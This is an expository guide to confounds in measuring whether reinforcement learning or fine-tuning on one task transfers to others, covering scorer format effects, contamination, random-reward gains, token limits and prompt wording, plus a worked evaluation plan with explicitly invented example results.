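Even with equal training budgets, a model trained on equations can gain 10 points on medical questions without reasoning about them any better. For example, the scoring program may be able to parse more of its answers. Similar problems can hide a real improvement. Chance, unequal training and test sets of unequal difficulty can also produce or hide apparent transfer, but the confounds below often leave traces in the model's responses, so many of the checks need no further training.

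### Answers that the scorer can't read

A scoring program usually looks for the answer in a particular place. RL on mathematics often rewards answers in a box (mathematical markup around the final answer), so the model learns to box its answers. If another test's scorer also looks for a box, the trained model's score rises even if its answers stay the same.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, describes a question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, that asks for a runner's average speed. The base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the RL model puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a scorer that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong. Over 500 questions, the measured gain from RL is 30.6 points with this scorer, but 9.8 points when the same responses are scored accepting either form.

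format gain = reported gain − gain when one scorer reads both forms

Here the format gain is 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Across four pairs of released models with about 7 billion parameters and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with scorers from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's scorer. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the gain. That share was 77% when language models read the responses instead, and 79% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to use a box.

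These percentages don't apply directly to published results, because Lyu used some of the scorers on tests their developers don't use them for. The 82% also counts only comparisons with a clear gain, and including the others lowers it to 75%. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

Format can also inflate apparent transfer from a particular reasoning habit. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples. They removed one condition from a true theorem, and the model had to find a case that met the remaining conditions but not the conclusion. They then tested it on ordinary mathematics (averages of four training runs):

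| Test | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Zouak and colleagues explain that their base model scored 0.13 on MATH-500 largely because it ignored the answer template, which it learned to follow during SFT. Training raised the score by 52 points, 42 of them from SFT. They count this gain among their strongest evidence that looking for counterexamples improves mathematical reasoning in general. The later gains from RL, 10 points on MATH-500 and 6 on GSM8K, are better evidence of transfer because the model was already following the template much more often.

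The simplest control is to rescore both models' stored responses with one program that accepts any clearly stated answer. The program can't be too lenient, though. In another test, Zouak and colleagues asked the models to recognise true theorems. Their original scorer fell back on the last "true" or "false" in a response, even in the middle of unfinished reasoning. It gave the base model 0.86 and the best RL model 0.69. When they counted only explicit verdicts, the scores were 0.27 and 0.65, which reversed the ranking. Someone should therefore read a sample of the responses that the two programs score differently.

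Another control is a format-only run, which rewards the model for any boxed answer, right or wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), and the model's MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward required a correct answer. Format alone doesn't explain the 13.8 points, because the model also began to write Python code in more of its solutions, and the gain disappeared when the researchers stopped rewarding responses with code. Rescoring is the cleaner control because a format-only run can change how a model reasons.

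### Test items that the model has seen

If a test was in the pretraining data, both the base model and the trained model may have memorised some of the answers. Subtracting the base model's score from the trained model's removes this advantage only if training doesn't make the model better at recalling those answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for memorised problems by giving models only the first part of each question. From "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the rest of a MATH-500 question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. These are the results when models saw the first 60% of each problem:

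| Test | Model | Rest of the question reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The Qwen model couldn't complete the LiveMathBench problems because they came out after the model did. The completion test is good at finding problems memorised word for word, but a low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only 0.4% of the questions in MinervaMath, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats that benchmark as contaminated.

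For a test that no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Adding a tiny number to |b| avoids division by zero. If the correct answer is 50, an answer of 49.8 earns about 0.90 and an answer of 40 earns 0.40.

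Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and validated it on 300 others. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of the untrained model's 16 attempts. With random rewards, any improvement was small and unstable, and it faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. But random rewards had noticeably raised the score on MATH-500. They conclude that the MATH-500 gains came from memorised answers.

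The partial-question results are strong evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't establish that contamination caused the gains, because it also changed the kind of problem and the reward. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on common benchmark questions with changed numbers, which it couldn't do by recalling answers alone.

Even so, freshly generated items are the right control. For equations, this only takes new random numbers and structures. For law or medicine, someone has to write new cases after the model's release, and changing the names in an old case isn't enough.

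### Gains from meaningless rewards

Training can also bring out something the model could already do, without teaching it anything about the training problems. This is called elicitation. Shao and colleagues demonstrated it by replacing the usual reward with increasingly uninformative ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training and gained the following:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
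|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts by the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (each response had a 50% probability of reward) | 21.4 |

Researchers who used only the correct reward would probably have attributed all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

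Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen gain to a habit of writing Python code, which the model could not run, and predicting its output. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code. The model was right in 61% of the responses with code and 28% of those without. After training with random rewards, about 96% of responses contained code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, so it explains roughly half of the gain.

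The researchers produced a similar effect without any training. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B start each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a habit that helps one model can harm another.

Random rewards should raise and lower the probability of each piece of text equally often, so it is less obvious how they can favour any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much each round of updates can change a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, GRPO ignores further increases once a token is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, and further decreases once it is 20% less likely. Beyond either limit, only updates that move the probability back towards its original value take effect.

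For a token with a probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward effect remains. Likely text therefore tends to become even more likely, whatever the rewards. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved results.

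Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely text, but think that on MATH-500 this text is memorised answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a third explanation, that strong models lose less from random rewards because most of their attempts are good anyway, but describes the question as open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards had different results, so the quality of the attempts can't be the whole explanation.

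A transfer study doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it does need a sham-reward run, which uses the same base model, problems and number of steps but assigns rewards at random. Researchers should run the resulting model on every test, including the far-OOD ones. If random rewards on equations raise the medical score as much as correct rewards do, the gain doesn't depend on learning to solve equations. The gain may still be useful, and the model may even check its work more often, but the training only strengthened an existing tendency.

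The difference between the two runs, 7.7 points in the table above, is only a rough estimate of what the correct rewards added, because both runs may have strengthened the same habit and the correct rewards may also have improved it. Repeating the study with a second model family tests whether the result is specific to the first.

### Splits that test nothing new

Benchmarks usually come with a training split and a test split. To find out whether keeping them apart still makes a difference, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained some models on the training split and others, which they call oracles, on the test split itself. They then scored both on the test split:

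oracle gap = (oracle's score − score after training on the training split) / oracle's score

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, the gap was almost zero on all four benchmarks (scores in percent):

| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training split | RL on test split | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
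| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

A gap near zero means that training on the training split helped as much as training on the test questions themselves. The test split is then in-distribution, and a high score on it is no evidence about performance on harder or more distant tasks.

Every score rose, so the model learned something. If anything, the result suggests that what it learned from the training problems applied fully to new problems of the same kind. It isn't evidence of memorisation. The split is still useful for checking that the training worked.

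The oracle's score is not an upper limit either, because the oracle still failed on 26% of the MATH problems it had trained on. RL never gives the model a solution, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. A small gap may therefore partly reflect how little the model memorises during RL.

With SFT, the gap on MATH was much larger, at 35%. But the SFT oracle scored 64.2%, below the untrained model's 68.8%, so the gap is better evidence about how badly this SFT worked than about the benchmark. On HeadQA, the SFT oracles' reported scores match the untrained models' to two decimal places, which may be an error.

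Chen and colleagues also looked for weaknesses hidden by the average scores. They divided MATH into five difficulty levels and trained one model on each. The models had nearly the same average score, but the harder the level, the further the other models fell behind the one trained on it. In another test, they trained on 2,000 problems with similar wording and measured the gain on problems at five increasing distances in meaning from the training problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain fell from 7.25 points on the closest problems to −2.5 on the most distant. Each distance had only 80 problems, so the loss on the most distant amounts to two problems.

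Another test replaced a familiar mathematical rule with an invented one, such as a different order of operations. The RL model's accuracy was 41.2% on these problems and 74.8% on ordinary ones. This shows that the model has trouble with unfamiliar rules, but without the base model's scores we can't tell whether RL made this better or worse.

Researchers have to hold out whole task families to test transfer. An oracle run still helps, because it shows whether the held-out family can be learned at all, as direct training on the sheep puzzle did in Ge and colleagues' study.

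### Responses that run out of space

Every evaluation limits the length of a response. If a model reaches the limit before it gives an answer, the scorer marks the response wrong. A model that has learned to finish sooner can therefore gain points without solving any problem that the base model couldn't solve with a higher limit.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, measured how often responses ran out of space in a base model (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) and two models that others had trained from it with RL (DeepScaleR and ProRL). At a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its responses, DeepScaleR in 12.2% and ProRL in 2.0%. Doubling the limit roughly halved ProRL's advantage in the odds of success. At 32,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space in 5.6% of its responses.

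The token limit can change conclusions about whether RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Researchers often compare pass@k curves and look for the point where the base model overtakes the RL model. For DeepScaleR, the base model never overtook the RL model at 8,000 tokens. It did at 16,000, though that result could easily be chance, and at 32,000, where the result was statistically supported. On 1,060 other competition problems at the highest limit, Yang found that both 1.5-billion-parameter RL models fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

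A tight limit on output length can also hide a real improvement if training makes a model write more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports lower accuracy under tight limits even for models built to handle very long texts.

The share of unfinished responses bounds how much the length limit could have lowered a score. Suppose the base model scores 50% and leaves 30% of its responses unfinished, while the trained model scores 60% and leaves 2% unfinished. If the finished answers stayed the same, unlimited space could put the base model anywhere from 50% to 80% and the trained model from 60% to 62%, so the 10-point lead is inconclusive.

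Zouak and colleagues' theorem test was an extreme case. When they asked directly whether each theorem was true, the base model ran out of space without a verdict on 62% of items. It scored 0.36 overall but was right on more than nine in ten of the items on which it reached a verdict. (All the theorems were true, so a tendency to answer "true" would also have helped.)

Researchers should raise the limit on response length until few responses reach it, and report the share of unfinished responses for both models. They also need to compare response lengths, because a trained model may benefit from writing more rather than from a particular habit. Training on filler of the same length, as Gandhi and colleagues did, can separate these two effects.

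### Scores with no room to move

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.4% before Chen and colleagues trained it. RL on half of the training split raised this to 91.1%, and RL on the test questions themselves raised it only to 91.9%. When direct practice on the test adds so little, a habit learned elsewhere can't add much either, so a small gain is weak evidence for or against transfer.

Normalised gain corrects for some of this, but it assumes that a perfect score is possible. It therefore understates progress when some tasks are impossible or have wrong answer keys.

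If the base model scores very low on a test, the test can hide losses. In Zouak and colleagues' study, the base model solved none of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, so training couldn't have lowered the score. The RL models solved two or three on average, too few to say much about how their reasoning had changed. Tests on which the base model scores in the middle can show both gains and losses.

### The wording of the prompt

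Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also surprisingly sensitive to the prompt. Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding meaningless placeholder text raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. That is almost as much as it gained from training with random rewards.

RL normally uses the same prompt template throughout, so the trained model adapts to it. If the base model does badly with that template, using it to compare the two models exaggerates the gain from training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the scores of Qwen base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only brought it up to the score it had reached before training without the template. But removing the template isn't fair to every model, since *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*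 found that instruction-tuned models do much worse when the prompt departs from their training format.

A better control is to try several prompts on validation items and test each model with its own best one. The prompts should include some with a few solved examples. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if RL really improves reasoning, it should at least beat this kind of prompting, which requires no training.

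Researchers studying a particular habit should also test the base model with a prompt that tells it to use that habit. If the base model, when told to check its answer, does as well on medical questions as the trained model, the training has taught the model when to check rather than how. This is still a kind of transfer, because the trained model checks without being told. Researchers should therefore report the results with and without the instruction.

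### Confounds and their controls

| Confound | Telltale sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The base model scores below random guessing, or two scorers report very different gains | Rescore both models' responses with one program and read a sample; train a format-only model |
| Contamination | The model can complete test questions from their first part, or gains disappear on newer items | Use freshly generated items |
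| Elicitation | Random or wrong rewards also raise the score, or only one model family improves | Add a sham-reward run and a second model family |
| Split that tests nothing new | Training on the test split gives no advantage | Hold out whole task families |
| Token limit | One model leaves many more responses unfinished | Raise the limit and report unfinished responses |
| Response length | Scores rise along with a large increase in length | Train on filler of the same length |
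| Ceiling or floor | All trained models score nearly the same, or the base model scores close to zero | Choose tests on which the base model scores in the middle |
| Prompt wording | An irrelevant change to the prompt moves the base score by many points | Use each model's best prompt, including solved examples |

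## A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a model learns from arithmetic puzzles to check its answers by substitution, and a research team wants to know whether this habit also helps it on other tasks. The team, its results, and all assumptions below without a named source are invented.

The team generates ten families of arithmetic puzzles for training. In a puzzle from one family, someone multiplies a number by 4, adds 7 and gets 31, and the model must find the number. In a puzzle from another, nine coins, each 5p or 10p, are worth 65p in total, and the model must work out how many there are of each.

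### The test cells

| Cell | Example | Families | Items per family | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | A number times 4, plus 7, is 31 | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| Harder | The same kind of puzzle with eight operations | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Near-OOD | □ ▲ 4 ● 7 = 31, where ▲ means multiply and ● means add | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| Harder near-OOD | Eight operations in the new symbols | 10 | 40 | 20% |
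| Far-OOD, checkable | Which word becomes LQN when each letter moves three places along the alphabet? | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| Far-OOD, not checkable | What does INK become when each letter moves three places along the alphabet? | 60 | 20 | 50% |

The team matches cells on the base model's pass rates, then measures the base scores with new attempts.

Each far-OOD family has two versions built from the same material. Three more examples:

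| Material | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| A tenancy that ends two months after notice | It ended on 30 June. When did the tenant give notice? | The tenant gave notice on 30 April. When did it end? |
| A bus timetable | Which is the latest bus that reaches the museum by 10:00, with one change? | When does a passenger on the 8:15 reach the museum? |
| A chart of illnesses and symptoms | Which illness causes all four of these symptoms? | Which symptoms would a patient with these two illnesses have? |

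A checkable question gives a result or conditions that the right answer must satisfy, so the model can test its answer by substituting it. In the other version, the model can check its answer only by repeating its working.

Questions of pure recall, such as naming a capital city, would be a weaker control because reasoning of any kind hardly helps with them. A gain only on the checkable tasks could then come from better reasoning in general. The team therefore makes both versions take several steps.

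### The training arms

The team compares the base model with four kinds of training, or arms:

| Arm | Training |
|---|---|
| SFT with checks | 5,000 solutions that substitute the answer back into the puzzle |
| SFT without checks | Correct solutions to the same puzzles, made equally long by explaining the method in more detail |
| RL | GRPO on the same puzzles, with a reward for each correct answer |
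| Sham reward | The same as RL, except that every rollout has a 50% chance of a reward, right or wrong |

In a fifth of the solutions with checks, the first answer is wrong and the check leads to a correction. If every check confirmed the first answer, the model could learn to write checks as a formality.

The sham run has to use the same starting model and prompts as the RL run. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained little from the RL training that greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens had very different effects with and without an accompanying mathematics instruction.

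Each arm has four training runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and the sampling of rollouts. That makes 16 trained models and one base model. Each model attempts each of the 4,000 items eight times, for a total of 544,000 responses. Adding a second base model would roughly double the compute, but without one the conclusions apply to only one base model.

The team adds a null test and a positive control, both of a kind used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The null test compares two batches of responses from the base model and should find no difference. For the positive control, the team trains a model directly on separate items from the checkable far-OOD families to confirm that those tasks can be learned.

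### The paired difference and its standard error

For each item, the team subtracts the base model's success rate from the trained model's. If the base model succeeds in three of eight attempts and the trained model in five, the difference d is 0.25. The gain is the average difference, d̄. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its standard error over n independent items as:

standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

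Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both models tend to find the same items hard, and the subtraction removes this shared variation.

Miller also gives the number of items needed to detect a true gain of δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' true success rates. For each model, σ² is the average variance of a single attempt at a given item, and K is the number of attempts per item.

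The team borrows its assumptions from Miller's examples. Success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's rates then have a variance of 1/12, and σ² is 1/6. Miller puts ω² at 1/9, but this seems to be a slip, because 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 is 1/12. (With the corrected value, an example that Miller says needs 969 questions needs about 727.)

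To detect a five-point gain, the team needs about 1,310 items with one attempt each, or about 390 with eight. It may need fewer, because the results of a model and its fine-tuned version are probably correlated more strongly than the 0.5 assumed here.

Pairing and repeated attempts also let real tests detect much smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. Two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without either technique, but by only 2 to 4 points with both.

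*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured how much a model's score varies when the same test is repeated. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the standard deviation was 4.8 points over ten evaluations on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and 0.3 points over three evaluations on MATH500. One model's AIME score also varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so the team runs every evaluation on the same hardware and software.

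### Why the plan needs so many families

The figure of 390 items assumes that each item gives independent evidence about the gain. Items from the same family don't, because a model that learns to check bus times will probably do so throughout the timetable family. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per family, and ρ is the share of the variance in item differences that lies between families. The team assumes that ρ is 0.05, which means that the true gains in different families have a standard deviation of about 8 points. This is realistic, since the gains on the five left-out puzzles in Ge and colleagues' topology study had a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

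With eight attempts per item, and leaving out variation between training runs for now:

| Families | Items per family | Total items | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 4.3 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Using ten times as many items from the same four families would lower the smallest detectable gain by less than a point. With fewer than 20 families, no number of items would bring it down to 5 points. The figures for four families are also optimistic, because the team would have to estimate the variation between families from only four values, which would raise the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 3.18 standard errors.

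Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. One model's score had a standard deviation between samples of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the model's score on the full set only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still below 95% because ten templates give little information about how much templates vary.

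Those results are for a single model's score, and gains can be more or less clustered than scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports design effects of 2.4 to 12.4 for paired differences, with 36 tasks repeated 13 times each. The team should therefore estimate ρ in a pilot. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for this estimate. The pilot sources must not appear in the final test.

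The team needs many families because it wants to draw a conclusion about checkable tasks in general. If it cared only about bus timetables, tenancies and two other kinds of question, it could treat those four families as fixed and add more items instead, but the result would apply only to those four.

Each arithmetic cell has ten families and can detect gains of about 9 points once variation between training runs is included. That is enough to confirm that training worked, but not to detect small effects on harder or altered puzzles.

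The team averages the gain within each family, then calculates the standard error from the 60 averages. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) recommends a mixed model, which estimates the effects of language models, questions and groups of questions together. In that model, each group has one effect shared by all the language models, so the effect cancels out when one language model's score is subtracted from another's. A transfer study would have to add a term that lets the gain differ between families, or the standard error would be too small.

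### Variation between training runs

Calculations based only on test items ignore the fact that another training run might have produced a better or worse model. If s is the standard deviation between runs and R is the number of runs, this adds s²/R to the variance of the gain. The team assumes that s is 2 points:

standard error = √(1.43² + 2²/4) = 1.74 points

The smallest detectable gain over the base model is then 2.8 × 1.74, or about 4.9 points. Three runs would give 5.1 points, slightly above the target. A comparison between two trained arms includes this variation twice, which raises the standard error to 2.0 points and the detectable difference to 5.6.

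Published values of s differ widely. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), s was 0.4 to 0.6 points for an average of six mathematics tests. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tested five domains separately, it was mostly between 1 and 3 points but reached 6.9 for code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that its RL experiments would need 16 runs per arm to establish a 5-point gain and about 99 to establish a 2-point gain. At the usual 80% power, those run counts imply that s is about 5 points. With the same s, the invented team's four runs could detect only gains of about 8 points or more over the base model.

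Training runs that score similarly on the trained task can score differently on other tasks. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech recognition model had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings from the training source. On recordings from another source, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The team therefore has to measure s directly on the far-OOD tasks.

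With four runs, the estimate of s could easily be half or double the true value. Pooling the estimates from all four arms helps if the arms vary about equally. That assumption may be close enough to the truth, since *SD-Search* (2026) found that a method using SFT was only slightly more stable than two using RL.

The team also uses the same four seeds for both SFT arms, so paired runs see the puzzles in the same order. The Illusion of Diversity used paired seeds to compare GRPO with its variant VEPO. On the smaller of its two models, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in the three pairs, a much steadier gap than the variation within each method would suggest. Three pairs are too few to rely on, so the calculations above assume no benefit from pairing.

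### Rules fixed before training

The team's main claim concerns SFT, because only the SFT arms vary the habit directly. It will conclude that checking transferred usefully to distant tasks if the SFT model with checks meets all these conditions:

- On in-distribution puzzles, it checks more often and scores higher than the base model.
- On checkable far-OOD tasks, it also checks more often and scores higher than the base model.
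- On the same tasks, it scores higher than the SFT model without checks.
- It gains more on checkable far-OOD tasks than on those it can't check.

The claim requires every condition to be statistically significant at the 5% level. One lucky result isn't enough to support it, so the claim needs no correction for multiple tests.

The other comparisons do need a correction. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, comparing every pair produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. Holm's method reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models, 5 of the 15 differences were significant before this correction and 3 after. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can apply the correction and calculate clustered standard errors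 and sample sizes.

Two results would count against transfer, provided that training worked on the in-distribution puzzles and the positive control improved:

- The share of traces with a check rises by fewer than 10 percentage points on checkable far-OOD tasks. The habit has then hardly carried over, whatever happens to the score.
- The 95% confidence interval for the lead over SFT without checks on those tasks lies entirely below 5 points. Any benefit from the checks is then smaller than the team set out to find.

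If the true lead is zero, the team has about a 70% chance of ruling out a five-point benefit. An interval that includes both 0 and 5 is inconclusive, so a nonsignificant result alone isn't evidence against transfer.

The check rates come from a language-model judge, whose errors add further uncertainty. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications because they ignored the choice of judge and prompt wording. The team therefore labels a sample of traces with several judges and prompts, and compares the labels with human ones.

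Check rates may vary less between training runs than scores do. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores differed more between three runs of the same SFT recipe than they did with any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek, as they were trained to do.

### A result that supports transfer

The table shows invented gains over the base model in percentage points. The last column shows the share of traces on checkable far-OOD tasks that include a check. The base model's share is 10%.

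| Arm | In-distribution | Harder | Near-OOD | Harder near-OOD | Far, checkable | Far, not checkable | Traces with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with checks | +28 | +16 | +19 | +10 | +8 | +1 | 55% |
| SFT without checks | +22 | +7 | +13 | +4 | +1 | +1 | 11% |
| RL | +30 | +17 | +20 | +10 | +7 | +2 | 38% |
| Sham reward | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 12% |

The SFT model with checks gains 8 points on checkable far-OOD tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.4. It beats the SFT model without checks by 7 points (3.1 to 10.9), so longer solutions and practice with the same puzzles can't explain the gain.

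It also gains 7 points more on the checkable tasks than on the others. Even if errors in the two sets are unrelated, the interval for this difference is 2.2 to 11.8 points. Better formatting or fewer unfinished responses should have raised both scores. If the differences in check rates are also significant, the result meets all the conditions.

The RL result supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about checking. The RL model checks more often and gains 6 points more than the sham-reward model on checkable tasks. However, correct rewards may have strengthened other habits too, and the plan has no RL arm that leaves out only the checks.

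### A result that only looks like transfer

Here is another invented outcome of the same experiment:

| Arm | In-distribution | Harder | Near-OOD | Harder near-OOD | Far, checkable | Far, not checkable | Traces with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with checks | +28 | +16 | +19 | +10 | +8 | +8 | 12% |
| SFT without checks | +27 | +15 | +19 | +9 | +8 | +7 | 11% |
| RL | +30 | +17 | +20 | +10 | +7 | +8 | 13% |
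| Sham reward | +9 | +5 | +8 | +4 | +7 | +7 | 10% |

The SFT model with checks has the same first five gains as before. A study that compared only this model with the base model and included no uncheckable tasks would report an 8-point far transfer in both cases.

This time the SFT model without checks does just as well on the checkable tasks. The interval for the difference is −3.9 to 3.9, which rules out a five-point benefit. The gain is also as large where checking can't help, and the model trained to check hardly ever checks its answers on distant tasks. Both results the team named in advance as evidence against transfer have occurred.

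The sham-reward model gains 7 points on both kinds of far-OOD task, so the team would next examine answer formats, unfinished responses and abilities the base model already had.

The scores in this table could also occur with a check rate of 55%. In that case, the habit would have transferred to distant tasks without improving the answers.
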